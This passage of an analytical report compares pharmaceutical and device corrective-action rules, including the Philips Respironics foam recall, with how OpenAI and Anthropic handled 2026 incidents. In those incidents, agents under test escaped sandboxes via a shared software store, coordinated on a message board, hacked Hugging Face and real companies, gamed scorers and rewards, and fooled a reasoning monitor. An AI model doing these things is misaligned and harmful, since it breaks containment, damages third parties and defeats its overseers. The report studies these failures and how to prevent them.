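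Every one of those companies was supposed to have a quality unit that checked its investigations, so requiring one does not guarantee sound investigations. The warning letters don't show how often quality units fail, because the FDA sends them to companies where it has found trouble. The count also leaves out the bad batches that quality units stopped.

A later consent order, described in Pink Sheet, required Barr to report out-of-specification results to the FDA, including those whose cause it never found. Barr had to report within three working days of determining the cause or 30 days of the result, whichever came first. This requirement lasted until two years after the FDA approved the company's validation of the product concerned. The only exception was for results that Barr had clearly documented as laboratory error. The exception gave Barr a reason to blame the laboratory, so the order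 would work only if the FDA was willing to check that documentation.

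## How device makers run CAPA, and the Philips Respironics recall

Of the three industries, only device makers have had a binding federal rule titled "corrective and preventive action". The rule, section 820.100 of Title 21, was in force from June 1997 until February 1, 2026, and explicitly required companies to look for recurring problems. Philips Respironics, one of the companies it covered, knew for years before telling users that foam inside its breathing machines was breaking down.

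### The old rule, element by element

Suppose a company makes portable infusion pumps, which feed medicine into a patient's vein, and hospitals complain that the batteries die early. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), the company needed procedures for seven things.

1. Analyze data. The company studies complaints, returned pumps, service records, audit reports and other sources for existing and potential causes of trouble. The list includes concessions, which are recorded permissions to use a product that fails a specification. The company must use suitable statistics "where necessary to detect recurring quality problems".
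2. Investigate the cause, whether it is in the pump, the way workers build it or the quality system itself.
3. Identify the action that will correct the problem and prevent its return, such as a different battery.
4. Verify or validate that the action works and does not harm the device. Engineers might confirm that the new battery lasts as long as its specification says (verification) or that it lasts through a real hospital shift (validation).
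5. Implement the change and record it.
6. Tell the people directly responsible for the product's quality, such as the battery buyers.
7. Submit the problem and the action to management for review.

The company had to document every step. The rule lists checking the action before implementing it. That order makes sense for a battery, but a laboratory test can't show that complaints from hospitals have stopped, and the rule did not clearly require a second check a year later.

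The statistics in the first element can be simple. If the company normally receives four battery complaints a month and receives nine in March, someone should look into it, because chance alone would produce a month that bad only about 2 percent of the time. If the company tracks twenty kinds of complaint this way, it will get about five false alarms a year. It also has to count complaints per pump in use, because twice as many pumps should produce twice as many complaints. The method fails if clerks file the same problem under different categories, such as "battery", "screen went dark" and "user error".

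A separate section required a designated unit to review every complaint. If the unit decided not to investigate one, it had to record the reason and the name of the person responsible for that decision. It could skip an investigation if the company had already investigated a similar complaint. This saves work, but a weak first investigation can then be used to justify not investigating many later complaints.

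In its training on the old rule, FDA told companies that their CAPA procedures must cover suspect devices they had already distributed as well as those still in the warehouse, and possibly other product lines. Its slides on data sources also included similar devices made by competitors.

The old rule did not require anyone independent to approve closing a CAPA. It required device makers to give people who assess quality the independence they needed, but it did not assign anyone a duty like that of a drug maker's quality unit.

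### What ISO 13485 changed

Since February 2, 2026, the Quality Management System Regulation has required device makers to follow ISO 13485:2016 instead of the older Quality System Regulation. FDA made the change mainly because many companies already had to comply with both. In the final rule, *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), FDA estimated net savings of about $532 million a year and called the two sets of requirements substantially similar when taken as a whole.

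The old section 820.100 now corresponds mainly to three clauses. Clause 8.4 requires a company to collect and analyze data to show that its quality system is suitable and effective. The data must include customer feedback, trends in products and processes, and information from suppliers and audits. Clause 8.5.2 requires the company to eliminate the causes of nonconformities so that they do not recur. Clause 8.5.3 requires it to eliminate the causes of potential nonconformities so that they do not occur.

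| Point | Section 820.100, until February 1, 2026 | ISO 13485, since February 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding repeat problems | Statistics where necessary to detect them | The company chooses its methods, including statistics, and must analyze trends |
| Accepted defects (concessions) | Named as data to analyze | Not named in clause 8.4 |
| Speed | Not mentioned | Corrective action "without undue delay" |
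| Amount of effort | Not mentioned | In proportion to the effects of the problem |
| Checking the action | Verify or validate that it works and does no harm | Verify that it does no harm, and separately review whether it worked |
| Telling the people responsible | Explicit | A general duty to communicate, in another clause |
| Management review | Explicit | Required in another clause |
| Independent approval of closure | Absent | Absent |

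The separate review of effectiveness is the most useful improvement. A company that tests the pump's new battery in the laboratory must now also review whether the fix worked, which it can do properly only after hospitals have used the battery for a while. The phrase "without undue delay" also helps, because an inspector can cite it against a CAPA that has been open for two years. But it sets no number of days, so it leaves about as much room for argument as the nuclear rule's "promptly".

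The main thing missing from the CAPA clauses is the old rule's phrase about recurring problems. The stated purpose of clause 8.4 is to show that the quality system works, and a company can fill a report with charts that show this without looking for recurring failures. An inspector can still object by reading clause 8.4's mention of trends together with clause 8.5.2's duty to prevent recurrence, but under the old rule one provision was enough.

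Dropping concessions from the list is a smaller loss, because a company can treat them as data on whether its products meet requirements. It still matters for the comparison with AI, because a developer that accepts a finding as a known risk has in effect granted a concession. Several similar acceptances may add up to a problem that nobody would have accepted as a whole.

Two changes outside the CAPA clauses weaken accountability. The old rule required every design review to include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review. Several commenters noted that the new rule dropped this requirement, and FDA agreed. It said that the ISO clause, which requires representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists, lets companies balance staffing against the "important contribution of independent review". Many corrective actions are design changes, so a redesigned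 battery compartment could now go through review without such a person present. The new text on complaints also requires companies to give the reason for not investigating, but it no longer mentions the name of the person who decided.

FDA's final rule does separate corrections from corrective actions in complaint records. The old rule had companies record any "corrective action" taken on a complaint, and a commenter pointed out that ISO 13485 treats the two as different. A record can now show whether the company replaced one hospital's pump (a correction) or removed the cause of the failure (a corrective action).

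### Does an inspector still have to look at CAPA?

Until February, FDA inspectors organized their visits around four parts of a company's quality system, including CAPA. FDA's old instructions to inspectors, *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2023), divided most visits into abbreviated, comprehensive and follow-up inspections. According to *QMSR Is Live, QSIT Is Gone*, a guide to the change by the consultancy The FDA Group, inspectors reviewed CAPA in both abbreviated and comprehensive inspections and cited it more often than any other requirement.

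The consultancy also writes, correctly, that CAPA is "no longer a mandatory element in most inspection types". FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026, program 7382.850) sorts the quality system into six areas and gives inspectors two models for covering them. Model 2 lists the elements they must evaluate, including corrective action and preventive action. Under Model 1 they must evaluate at least one element in each area. CAPA falls under "Measurement, Analysis, and Improvement", which has ten elements, so a Model 1 inspector can meet the minimum for that area by evaluating how the company handles customer feedback instead.

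| Type of inspection | Model | Corrective and preventive action |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, when the last inspection or audit led to no regulatory action | 1 | Optional |
| Routine, for a company with no inspection history or with risk factors | 2 | Required |
| Follow-up after FDA took regulatory action | 1 | Inspectors must check the fixes for earlier FDA findings; otherwise optional |
| In response to a complaint or other warning sign | 1 | Optional |
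| Assigned because of a specific product risk | 1 | Optional |
| Before FDA approves a high-risk device | 2 | Required |
| After FDA approves a high-risk device | 1 | Optional, but inspectors should follow up on earlier findings |

Counting types may understate the change, because a company that passed its last inspection moves to the first row and stays there as long as it keeps passing. Those companies probably receive a large share of routine visits.

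But inspectors are likely to look at CAPA more often than the minimum requires. FDA tells them to choose elements according to the risks they see in complaints, injury reports and recalls, and to widen the inspection when they find a problem. A growing number of complaints about one failure is therefore likely to lead them to CAPA. The program's examples of serious deficiencies include a company deciding against an investigation or corrective action because it failed to analyze data or use current risk information, with harm to patients as a result. The FDA Group expects most inspectors to keep asking for CAPA records.

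Routine inspection of CAPA didn't ensure good CAPA systems either. *Analysis of FDA warning letters issued to US medical device companies* (Anderson and Tan, 2023) covers letters about CAPA problems from 2013 to 2019, when such inspections were still standard.

The main drawback of the change is its greater reliance on inspectors' judgment. The new program has no sampling tables, so inspectors decide how many records to read. They also need to understand a company's risk files well enough to see which element matters. FDA trained specialists for this, but Kimberly Trautman, a former FDA official whom the consultancy cites, says a significant number of them left the agency over the past year. A generalist in a hurry might choose the element that is easiest to check, whereas the old approach would have required them to open at least some CAPA files.

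Many device makers do not get routine FDA inspections because they take part in the Medical Device Single Audit Program. Approved private organizations audit them on behalf of several countries' regulators, and FDA reviews the audit reports. FDA can still inspect these companies for cause.

### Opening internal audits and management reviews

Device makers must audit their own quality systems, and their top managers must periodically review how well those systems work. Under the old rule, FDA inspectors could not demand the resulting reports, or the reports of a company's audits of its suppliers. They could ask an executive to certify in writing that the audits and reviews had taken place on given dates and that the company had undertaken any necessary corrective action, but the certificate did not have to include the auditors' findings.

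The new regulation has no such exemption. Many commenters asked FDA to keep it, and several worried that audit and review reports would become less complete or less useful without it. An auditor who expects an inspector to read the report may write "some complaint files were incomplete" instead of "we found 40 complaints about the same failure and nobody had read them together". The managers who could have fixed the problem soonest then get a weaker warning.

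FDA gave several reasons for refusing. Other countries' regulators and private auditors already read these reports, so companies that sell abroad would face no extra burden. The reports already exist and are easy to provide. FDA inspectors could already see the underlying complaints and nonconformities, and the corrective actions that resulted from audits. FDA said that robust audits are fundamental to the culture of quality it expects companies to embrace.

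This addresses the cost of producing the documents better than it addresses whether auditors will be candid. FDA could have argued that companies under ISO 13485 still write useful audit reports even though outsiders read them, but it cited no evidence on this. *Understanding FDA's Risk-Based Inspection Model Under QMSR* (Mullen and Baumhardt, 2026), a law firm's analysis, leaves open whether companies will now put less detail into their audits. It also notes that inspectors may look at records from before February 2026. Those records may include old audit reports, which some auditors wrote frankly because they expected inspectors not to see them.

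Writing less has its own risk for the company, however, because a problem left out of an audit report may still show up in other records. The FDA Group warns that if internal audits find nothing wrong while complaints rise and CAPAs pile up, inspectors will be able to see the mismatch.

Regulators have a stronger case for access to management reviews than to internal audits. A management review records what executives knew and decided, which a regulator needs to see when a company has left a known danger in place. An internal audit depends on the candor of employees who may be criticizing their own bosses. FDA could have opened the reviews and kept the audits closed, at least until it had some evidence about how auditors would react, but it treated them alike. Anyone who gives a regulator access to an AI developer's records could usefully make the same distinction, because a red team's rough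 notes are more like an audit report, and the decision to release a model despite the red team's findings is more like a management review.

### Philips Respironics: what the company knew and when

Philips Respironics, an American subsidiary of the Dutch company Philips, makes ventilators and CPAP machines. A CPAP (continuous positive airway pressure) machine keeps a sleeping person's airway open by blowing air through a mask. To make its machines quieter, the company fitted them with polyester-based polyurethane foam, close to the air the patient breathes. In heat and humidity, this foam can crumble into particles and give off chemicals.

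On June 14, 2021, Philips recalled machines it had made since 2009. It first estimated that three to four million were affected, and later about 5.5 million. FDA put the recall in its most serious class. FDA inspectors then visited the company's plant in Murrysville, Pennsylvania, from late August to early November, and the agency published their list of observations. The list records what the inspectors believe they found and is not a final FDA ruling.

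| Date | What happened, according to the inspectors |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | Philips becomes aware that the foam is degrading |
| August 2016 | The foam's supplier confirms it by email |
| April 2016 to January 2021 | At least 14 tests, assessments or other instances show that the company knew of concerns about the foam |
| June 2019 | Philips opens a formal CAPA |
| January 2020 | Senior managers know of the problem by this date at the latest |
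| April 2021 | Philips analyzes its foam complaints and takes further corrective action |

Before it opened the CAPA, Philips had introduced a maintenance procedure for its Trilogy ventilators. The inspectors did not accept this as a substitute for a full investigation. The procedure was closer to a correction than to a corrective action, since it dealt with foam in machines that came in for service and left the same material in millions of others.

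When the inspectors searched the company's complaint files back to 2008 for words such as "particles", "debris" and "black", they found more than 222,000 records. Many of these probably had nothing to do with the foam, because the same words also describe dust and dirty filters. The company's own analysis in April 2021 found 1,254 complaints since 2014 that were related or possibly related to foam degradation. The true number is hard to know, because a customer who finds black specks in a mask may not realize the machine contains foam.

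Philips has said that the early complaints were few, that it evaluated them case by case, and that it acted once it understood their significance in early 2021. Its recall notice gave the complaint rate for 2020 as 0.03 percent. That low rate is not very reassuring, because the foam was inside the case and patients could breathe in fine particles or gases for years without noticing. An AI developer that measures a failure by user reports will likewise undercount errors that users can't recognize.

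### The step that failed

Philips didn't need statistics to discover the problem, because by August 2016 it had reports of degrading foam and its supplier's confirmation. Better trending would still have helped, since trending is supposed to keep companies from evaluating complaints case by case.

The system failed at grading, the step where staff decide whether a known problem needs a formal CAPA. Nearly four years passed between the company's first awareness of the problem and the formal CAPA. The old rule made it fairly easy to put this decision off. It required a company to record why it chose not to investigate a complaint and who was responsible for that choice, and to document whether a product that failed its specifications needed an investigation. But section 820.100 did not require anyone to record why a known problem was staying out of CAPA. As at Davis-Besse, people dealt with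 parts of the problem without having to justify going no further.

Opening the CAPA did not protect patients quickly either. Philips kept making machines with the suspect foam for about 22 months after opening it in June 2019, since the recall covered machines made up to April 26, 2021. Nuclear operators have to decide at once whether faulty safety equipment can still do its job. FDA's training on the old rule called for action on suspect devices before and after distribution, but section 820.100 set no deadline for deciding whether to keep selling them.

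Giving FDA inspectors access to management reviews might have shortened the delay. An inspector who read a frank record of what senior managers knew in January 2020 could have learned of the problem more than a year before the public did. At the time, the company could have withheld such a record from a routine inspection. Even with access, inspectors might not have seen it in time, because FDA postponed most routine inspections when the pandemic began that March.

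Reports to FDA gave no better warning. Between 2011 and April 2021 the agency received only 30 reports that Philips had linked to foam breakdown, and none described an injury or death. By the end of 2023 it had received more than 116,000, including 561 reports of deaths. FDA cautions that a report does not show that the device caused the harm, and publicity and lawsuits encourage people to file reports. The increase mainly shows that the earlier count had captured little of the problem.

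### The repairs, the consent decree and the position now

Philips replaced the foam in many machines with a silicone-based foam, and some of the repairs created new problems. In late 2022 the company reported that the new foam in some repaired Trilogy ventilators could come loose and block the air inlet. Some repaired ventilators also still contained particles of the old foam. In 2023 Philips recalled about 1,100 repaired sleep machines because it might have given them the wrong serial numbers, which could lead a machine to use another patient's settings. Both device rules require a company to check that a corrective action does no harm, and such a check should catch failures like these.

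In March 2022, FDA ordered Philips to notify patients and others about the recall because it considered the company's efforts inadequate. On April 9, 2024, a federal court in Pennsylvania entered a consent decree, an agreement between the government and the company that a judge can enforce. Philips may not sell most new sleep machines in the United States until it meets the decree's requirements, which include bringing in independent experts and carrying out a plan to finish the recall. It can still service machines that patients already have.

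How much harm the foam did is still in dispute. Philips published tests suggesting that the particles and gases were unlikely to cause appreciable harm to most users, but FDA said in October 2023 that the testing was not adequate to settle the question. In April 2024 Philips agreed to pay $1.1 billion to resolve US injury claims, without admitting fault or that its machines had injured anyone.

Philips expected to need several years to comply with the decree, so it was probably still in force in October 2026.

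## What AI developers did with test findings in 2026, and what the rules ask of them

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in. Four days later, OpenAI staff worked out that the company's own AI agents, which had been taking a test of their hacking ability, had probably carried it out. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records, and on July 30 Anthropic announced that its models had also broken into real systems during tests.

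Both companies have since published long accounts of what went wrong. An outsider can ask the same questions about these accounts that an inspector would ask about a plant: who recorded the finding, how staff graded it, what cause they gave, what they changed, who checked the change, and who decided that work could resume. The companies have disclosed a lot about the changes but almost nothing about who decided to resume work.

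### OpenAI's warnings before July

OpenAI measures how well its models can attack computers so it can decide what safeguards they need. For these tests, it switches off the usual safeguards, which would hide what a model can do, and runs the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access. The agents could still install software from an internal store that many sandboxes shared.

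In its August 26 technical report, OpenAI traced the trouble to May 8, when an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. OpenAI had made the task impossible by mistake. The agent tried to get out through the store and failed. Four days later, an agent with a similar problem left a note in the store asking others for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet through the store. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the notes and noticed agents going online against the rules.

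At a nuclear plant, that observation would have become a condition report. OpenAI didn't say whether the team recorded it, graded it or told anyone who could act on it.

On June 26, agents in a hacking test called ExploitGym took administrator control of the store, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the store to leave messages for one another and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

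A nuclear operator would have asked whether the sandbox could still contain the agents, and on June 27 anyone would have struggled to answer yes.

The test continued until the agents overloaded the store, which crashed late on July 4. This time responders discovered the takeover. They rebuilt the store, removed the credentials that the sandboxes shared, and blocked the weak points the agents had used. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and early on July 8, less than two days after the repair, agents were on the internet again. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store had failed on July 6, so a quick check that day would have suggested that the repair had worked.

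OpenAI had fixed the flaw the agents used, but the agents could still reach the store, still faced impossible tasks, and still tended to look for ways around them. Responders had noticed the message board on June 27, but the leaders of the incident response either didn't know about it or didn't grasp what it meant. At Davis-Besse, too, some people had information that the people in charge of the repair lacked.

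Agents set up a new message board on July 8, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

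When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI made the connection only after another alert on July 19, when agents broke into more of its systems and responders found credentials that Hugging Face had also reported stolen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

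### What OpenAI found, and who checked it

OpenAI attributed the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages from other agents. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The company then reviewed millions of past runs. It found that cheating and probing had become more common during training, partly because training had rewarded them. For example, an agent that was supposed to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy the original and got full credit. This investigation was much better than the one in early July. On July 6, OpenAI had reported the flaw to the store's developer, repaired its own copy, and gone back to testing, much like a plant that blames its fuel supplier and doesn't investigate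 further.

OpenAI described the agents as looking for solutions online, but METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had got each answer, though METR understands that it didn't. The right corrective action depends on the motive. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI should guard the answers better, but if they wanted to fool a scorer because they had tasks they couldn't solve honestly, removing those tasks would probably do more.

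METR's investigators had the raw evidence, which the auditors at Davis-Besse lacked. They read the message board and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. But there were only three investigators, they spent six days at OpenAI, and they had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they said were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted that some judgment calls in the drafting reflected a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

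The agreed scope left out OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. METR therefore checked the account of what the agents did, but there is no public record of anyone outside the company checking whether the fixes would work. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, were helping to validate its understanding of the agents' actions. The fixes went through OpenAI's usual safety governance, which includes an internal advisory group and a committee of the board, but OpenAI didn't publish what either concluded.

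### The restart on August 28

Right after the incident, OpenAI paused its most advanced models wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided workload by workload what could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold until smaller runs had provided more evidence about the models' behavior and the safeguards.

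OpenAI restarted that run on August 28. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the restart to new safety and security requirements that were in place by then, but it doesn't include the results of the smaller runs or identify who approved the restart. Two days before the restart, the technical report had noted that OpenAI still needed to clarify who owned certain decisions, including approving restoration. The company may well have decided carefully, but an outsider can't tell whether the person who approved the restart was also responsible for keeping the run on schedule.

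OpenAI's most useful change reverses the default of June 27, when the test continued because nobody had shown that it must stop. Now, if the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it watches, which is a lot for an alarm. It also believes the new system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but an incident is easier to detect when the monitor's designers have already studied it.

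OpenAI also wrote tests based on the incident, using ExploitGym's hardest tasks with tempting targets placed nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the July attack, went after those targets in 56 percent of the tests when it ran without its production safeguards. Astra, the next model, never did. This is a reasonable start on an effectiveness review, but OpenAI left out the number of tests, and a clean result means little without it. The tests also cover only a simulated version of a failure that OpenAI already knew about. A research prototype led the attack, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) compares the prototype in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI locked that model away, so the results don't show whether it would behave better now.

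The lockdown was incomplete at first. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by July 23, then found another saved version in use on July 29. A plant has the same difficulty determining the extent of a condition when its parts list is out of date.

### Was September a repeat?

On September 20, an agent in a training run got around a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training and testing that let its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press's September report instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed U.S. government websites.

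Criterion XVI requires a plant to prevent a significant condition from recurring. Whether the September incident would count as a recurrence depends on how one describes the condition. If the condition was a flaw in the software store, it can't have recurred, because OpenAI had removed the store from those research environments. If it was an agent reaching the internet from an environment meant to prevent that, the September incident was at least the third since May.

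The broader description is fairer. OpenAI used it in August, when it wrote that technical controls prohibited high-risk work from reaching the internet even indirectly, apart from a restricted cache service. It also said the cause was that models had learned in training to reach for tools they weren't supposed to use. The agent appears to have done this in September. An NRC inspector would ask why the earlier fix wasn't enough, whether or not the September run was the one OpenAI restarted on August 28.

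In OpenAI's partial defense, much of its August plan was still under way, and consulting a chatbot is far less serious than breaking into a company. But a nuclear plant would have to justify its interim measures, and at least one of the interim measures OpenAI published failed within about three weeks of the restart.

The second time, it responded more strictly, saying it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. On September 28, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). If the report is right, OpenAI held back the product, as a drug maker's quality unit does after a failed test. That protects customers, but it doesn't close the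 finding, because an unreleased model can still do damage. The model that led the July attack was never meant for release, and it did its damage inside OpenAI's own testing program.

### How Anthropic found its incidents

Anthropic's four incidents all happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but the partner's setup left the connection open. One model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Another attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. A third broke into strangers' accounts and stopped when it realized the accounts were real. The fourth, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, attacked outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

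Anthropic found three incidents that nobody there had recorded when they happened, the earliest in April. Staff began looking on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and searched about 141,000 transcripts, which log what a model did and the reasoning it wrote down. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

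The search had also missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access. Staff found them in August while preparing transcripts for METR, and they included an incident from January. Anthropic disclosed the incident in September, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million for Anthropic's model, Claude, to read. Claude found all four known incidents and no others as bad. This was a thorough second attempt to establish the extent of the condition. Finding the known incidents is a fair check on the search, though four is a small number to test it on.

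On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

### A cause that changed

In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehavior. The models had written in their reasoning that they were inside a simulation, and Anthropic accepted that they believed this. By September it had withdrawn that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements.

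The developer had changed its mind by running experiments. Staff restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence so that the systems looked more obviously real. The model became more willing to admit that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence left no doubt. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission. When staff added clues that it lacked permission, it went ahead much less often.

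These results point to different fixes. Clearer instructions about what is off limits might be enough for Opus 4.7, but they would do less for a model that explains away signs of danger. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how developers should investigate such behavior, argues that a simple filter will stop a model that made a mistake, but a model that deliberately works against its developer will get around it. If Anthropic had kept its first explanation, it could have closed the three findings by sealing the network connection.

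Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its training data and found no single root cause. The behavior had become less common in newer models, and Anthropic suspects that changes to its training tasks are responsible. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment on a related problem, in which Anthropic tested a suspected cause by deliberately reproducing it, something few nuclear plants could do. It trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not do so to the same degree.

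The experiment supports Anthropic's view that flawed training tasks contribute to such behavior but, as Anthropic says, doesn't prove that they caused the four incidents.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused outside testing of unreleased models' hacking ability, and briefly paused its own testing too. It now has software that blocks an agent's attempt to break out, ends the task and alerts a person. Its partners must verify that the sandbox is sealed before every test, confirm that each task has a solution, state the limits as instructions, and watch the tests as they run. They must also let the model try to escape, under supervision and without an internet connection, before real testing starts. Most of these steps go beyond correction because they remove conditions that made the incidents possible.

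The most developed example of a closure rule predates the incidents. In April, when its training tasks were multiplying faster than staff could check them, Anthropic froze changes to them for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks as faulty and required someone to certify each repaired task again before it could return to training. This recertification resembles the quality unit's review of a drug batch before release.

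Some reviewers dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. A good model would be the FDA's standard for throwing out a failed drug test, which requires a documented event that explains the result.

Anthropic has also responded to a finding by undoing training. In February, staff noticed that a model in training was writing notes addressed to "the reviewer", even on tasks that had no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. They discarded three days of training, returned to an earlier version of the model, and changed the tasks that had taught it the habit, much as a drug maker rejects a bad batch and corrects the cause.

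Anthropic published mixed evidence on whether the newer fixes work. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic cautions that the newer models took the action only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Still, a nuclear plant that cut a failure rate from 80 percent to 30 percent could not claim to have precluded repetition. For now, Anthropic is relying on other safeguards as compensatory measures. It found that the safeguards on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

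Another of its checks, an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. Davis-Besse's auditors made the same mistake by relying on the engineers' account.

METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents over eight weeks, or longer if both sides want. It will be able to interview employees and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

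| Question | OpenAI, July incident | Anthropic, four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Who recorded it | Staff and monitoring tools noticed signs from May; staff made the link to Hugging Face on July 20 | Nobody at the time; staff found three in July and one in August by searching old logs |
| Grade | No grade made public; severity levels still in development in August | Called serious; staff rated behavior in three of the incidents from green to red, by their own judgment |
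| Cause | Impossible tasks, persistence, messages between agents, and rewards for cheating in training | Open internet connection, biased reasoning and recklessness; no single root cause |
| Main changes | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring, a 30-minute rule for pausing, changes to training | Automatic blocking, rules for outside testers, new tests, changes to training |
| Who checked the changes | OpenAI, with its own tests and internal review | Anthropic, with its own tests |
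| Who decided to resume | Not public | Not public |

Neither company's account amounts to a register of findings. A list restricted to what models did in tests would also miss safeguards that fail without any model misbehaving. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such failure, which Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. Filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons had not been running on contractors' chats for eleven months. The nuclear definition of a condition adverse to quality would cover this because it includes deficiencies in equipment.

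### Duties to report and duties to correct

AI rules now include many duties to report incidents, which can end once the regulator has the report, but few duties to track a finding until someone shows that the problem is gone or accepts responsibility for leaving it unfixed.

| Text | Status | Reporting | Correction and tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Large developers must follow their own published framework |
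| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Large developers must follow their own published framework |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding on makers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents without undue delay | Document adversarial testing; track serious incidents and possible corrective measures |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary way to show compliance | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Root cause, related near misses, and updates until the incident is resolved |
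| EU AI Act, Articles 17 and 20 | Binding on makers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Serious incidents, under another article | Quality system; correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules |
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 10.2 | Voluntary standard | None | Cause, similar problems, action, review of effectiveness, records |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Not its main subject | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee |

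Most of California's categories require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, and the July attack caused none of these. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with the logs of their own work. But OpenAI found signs that they were trying to fool the automated graders and little sign that they were trying to fool human reviewers, so its lawyers could argue that the category didn't apply.

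The law does require one kind of follow-up. A large developer must let employees report serious dangers anonymously, and must give the person who reported one monthly updates on its investigation and response. NRC inspectors ask plant workers about the same kind of feedback. But the law's requirement covers only employees who believe there is a serious danger or a breach of the law, so an outside red teamer who files an ordinary finding has no right to these updates.

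The EU code comes closest to tracking a problem until it is solved. After the first report, a company that has signed the code sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must cover the causes and should include patterns the company has noticed, such as near misses, so it involves a small amount of trending. The duty begins only with a serious incident, so it wouldn't have applied to the notes that OpenAI's team saw in May. It is also debatable how far the code applies to a prototype that was never on the market, although GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market.

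Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to run a quality management system with written procedures for testing, record-keeping and incident reporting. It doesn't list corrective action. Article 20 does require corrective action, but much of what it describes is what the device industry calls correction. A company must make the faulty system comply or take it off the market. If the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the company must also investigate the causes. Article 20 doesn't require the company to check later whether the problem came back. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

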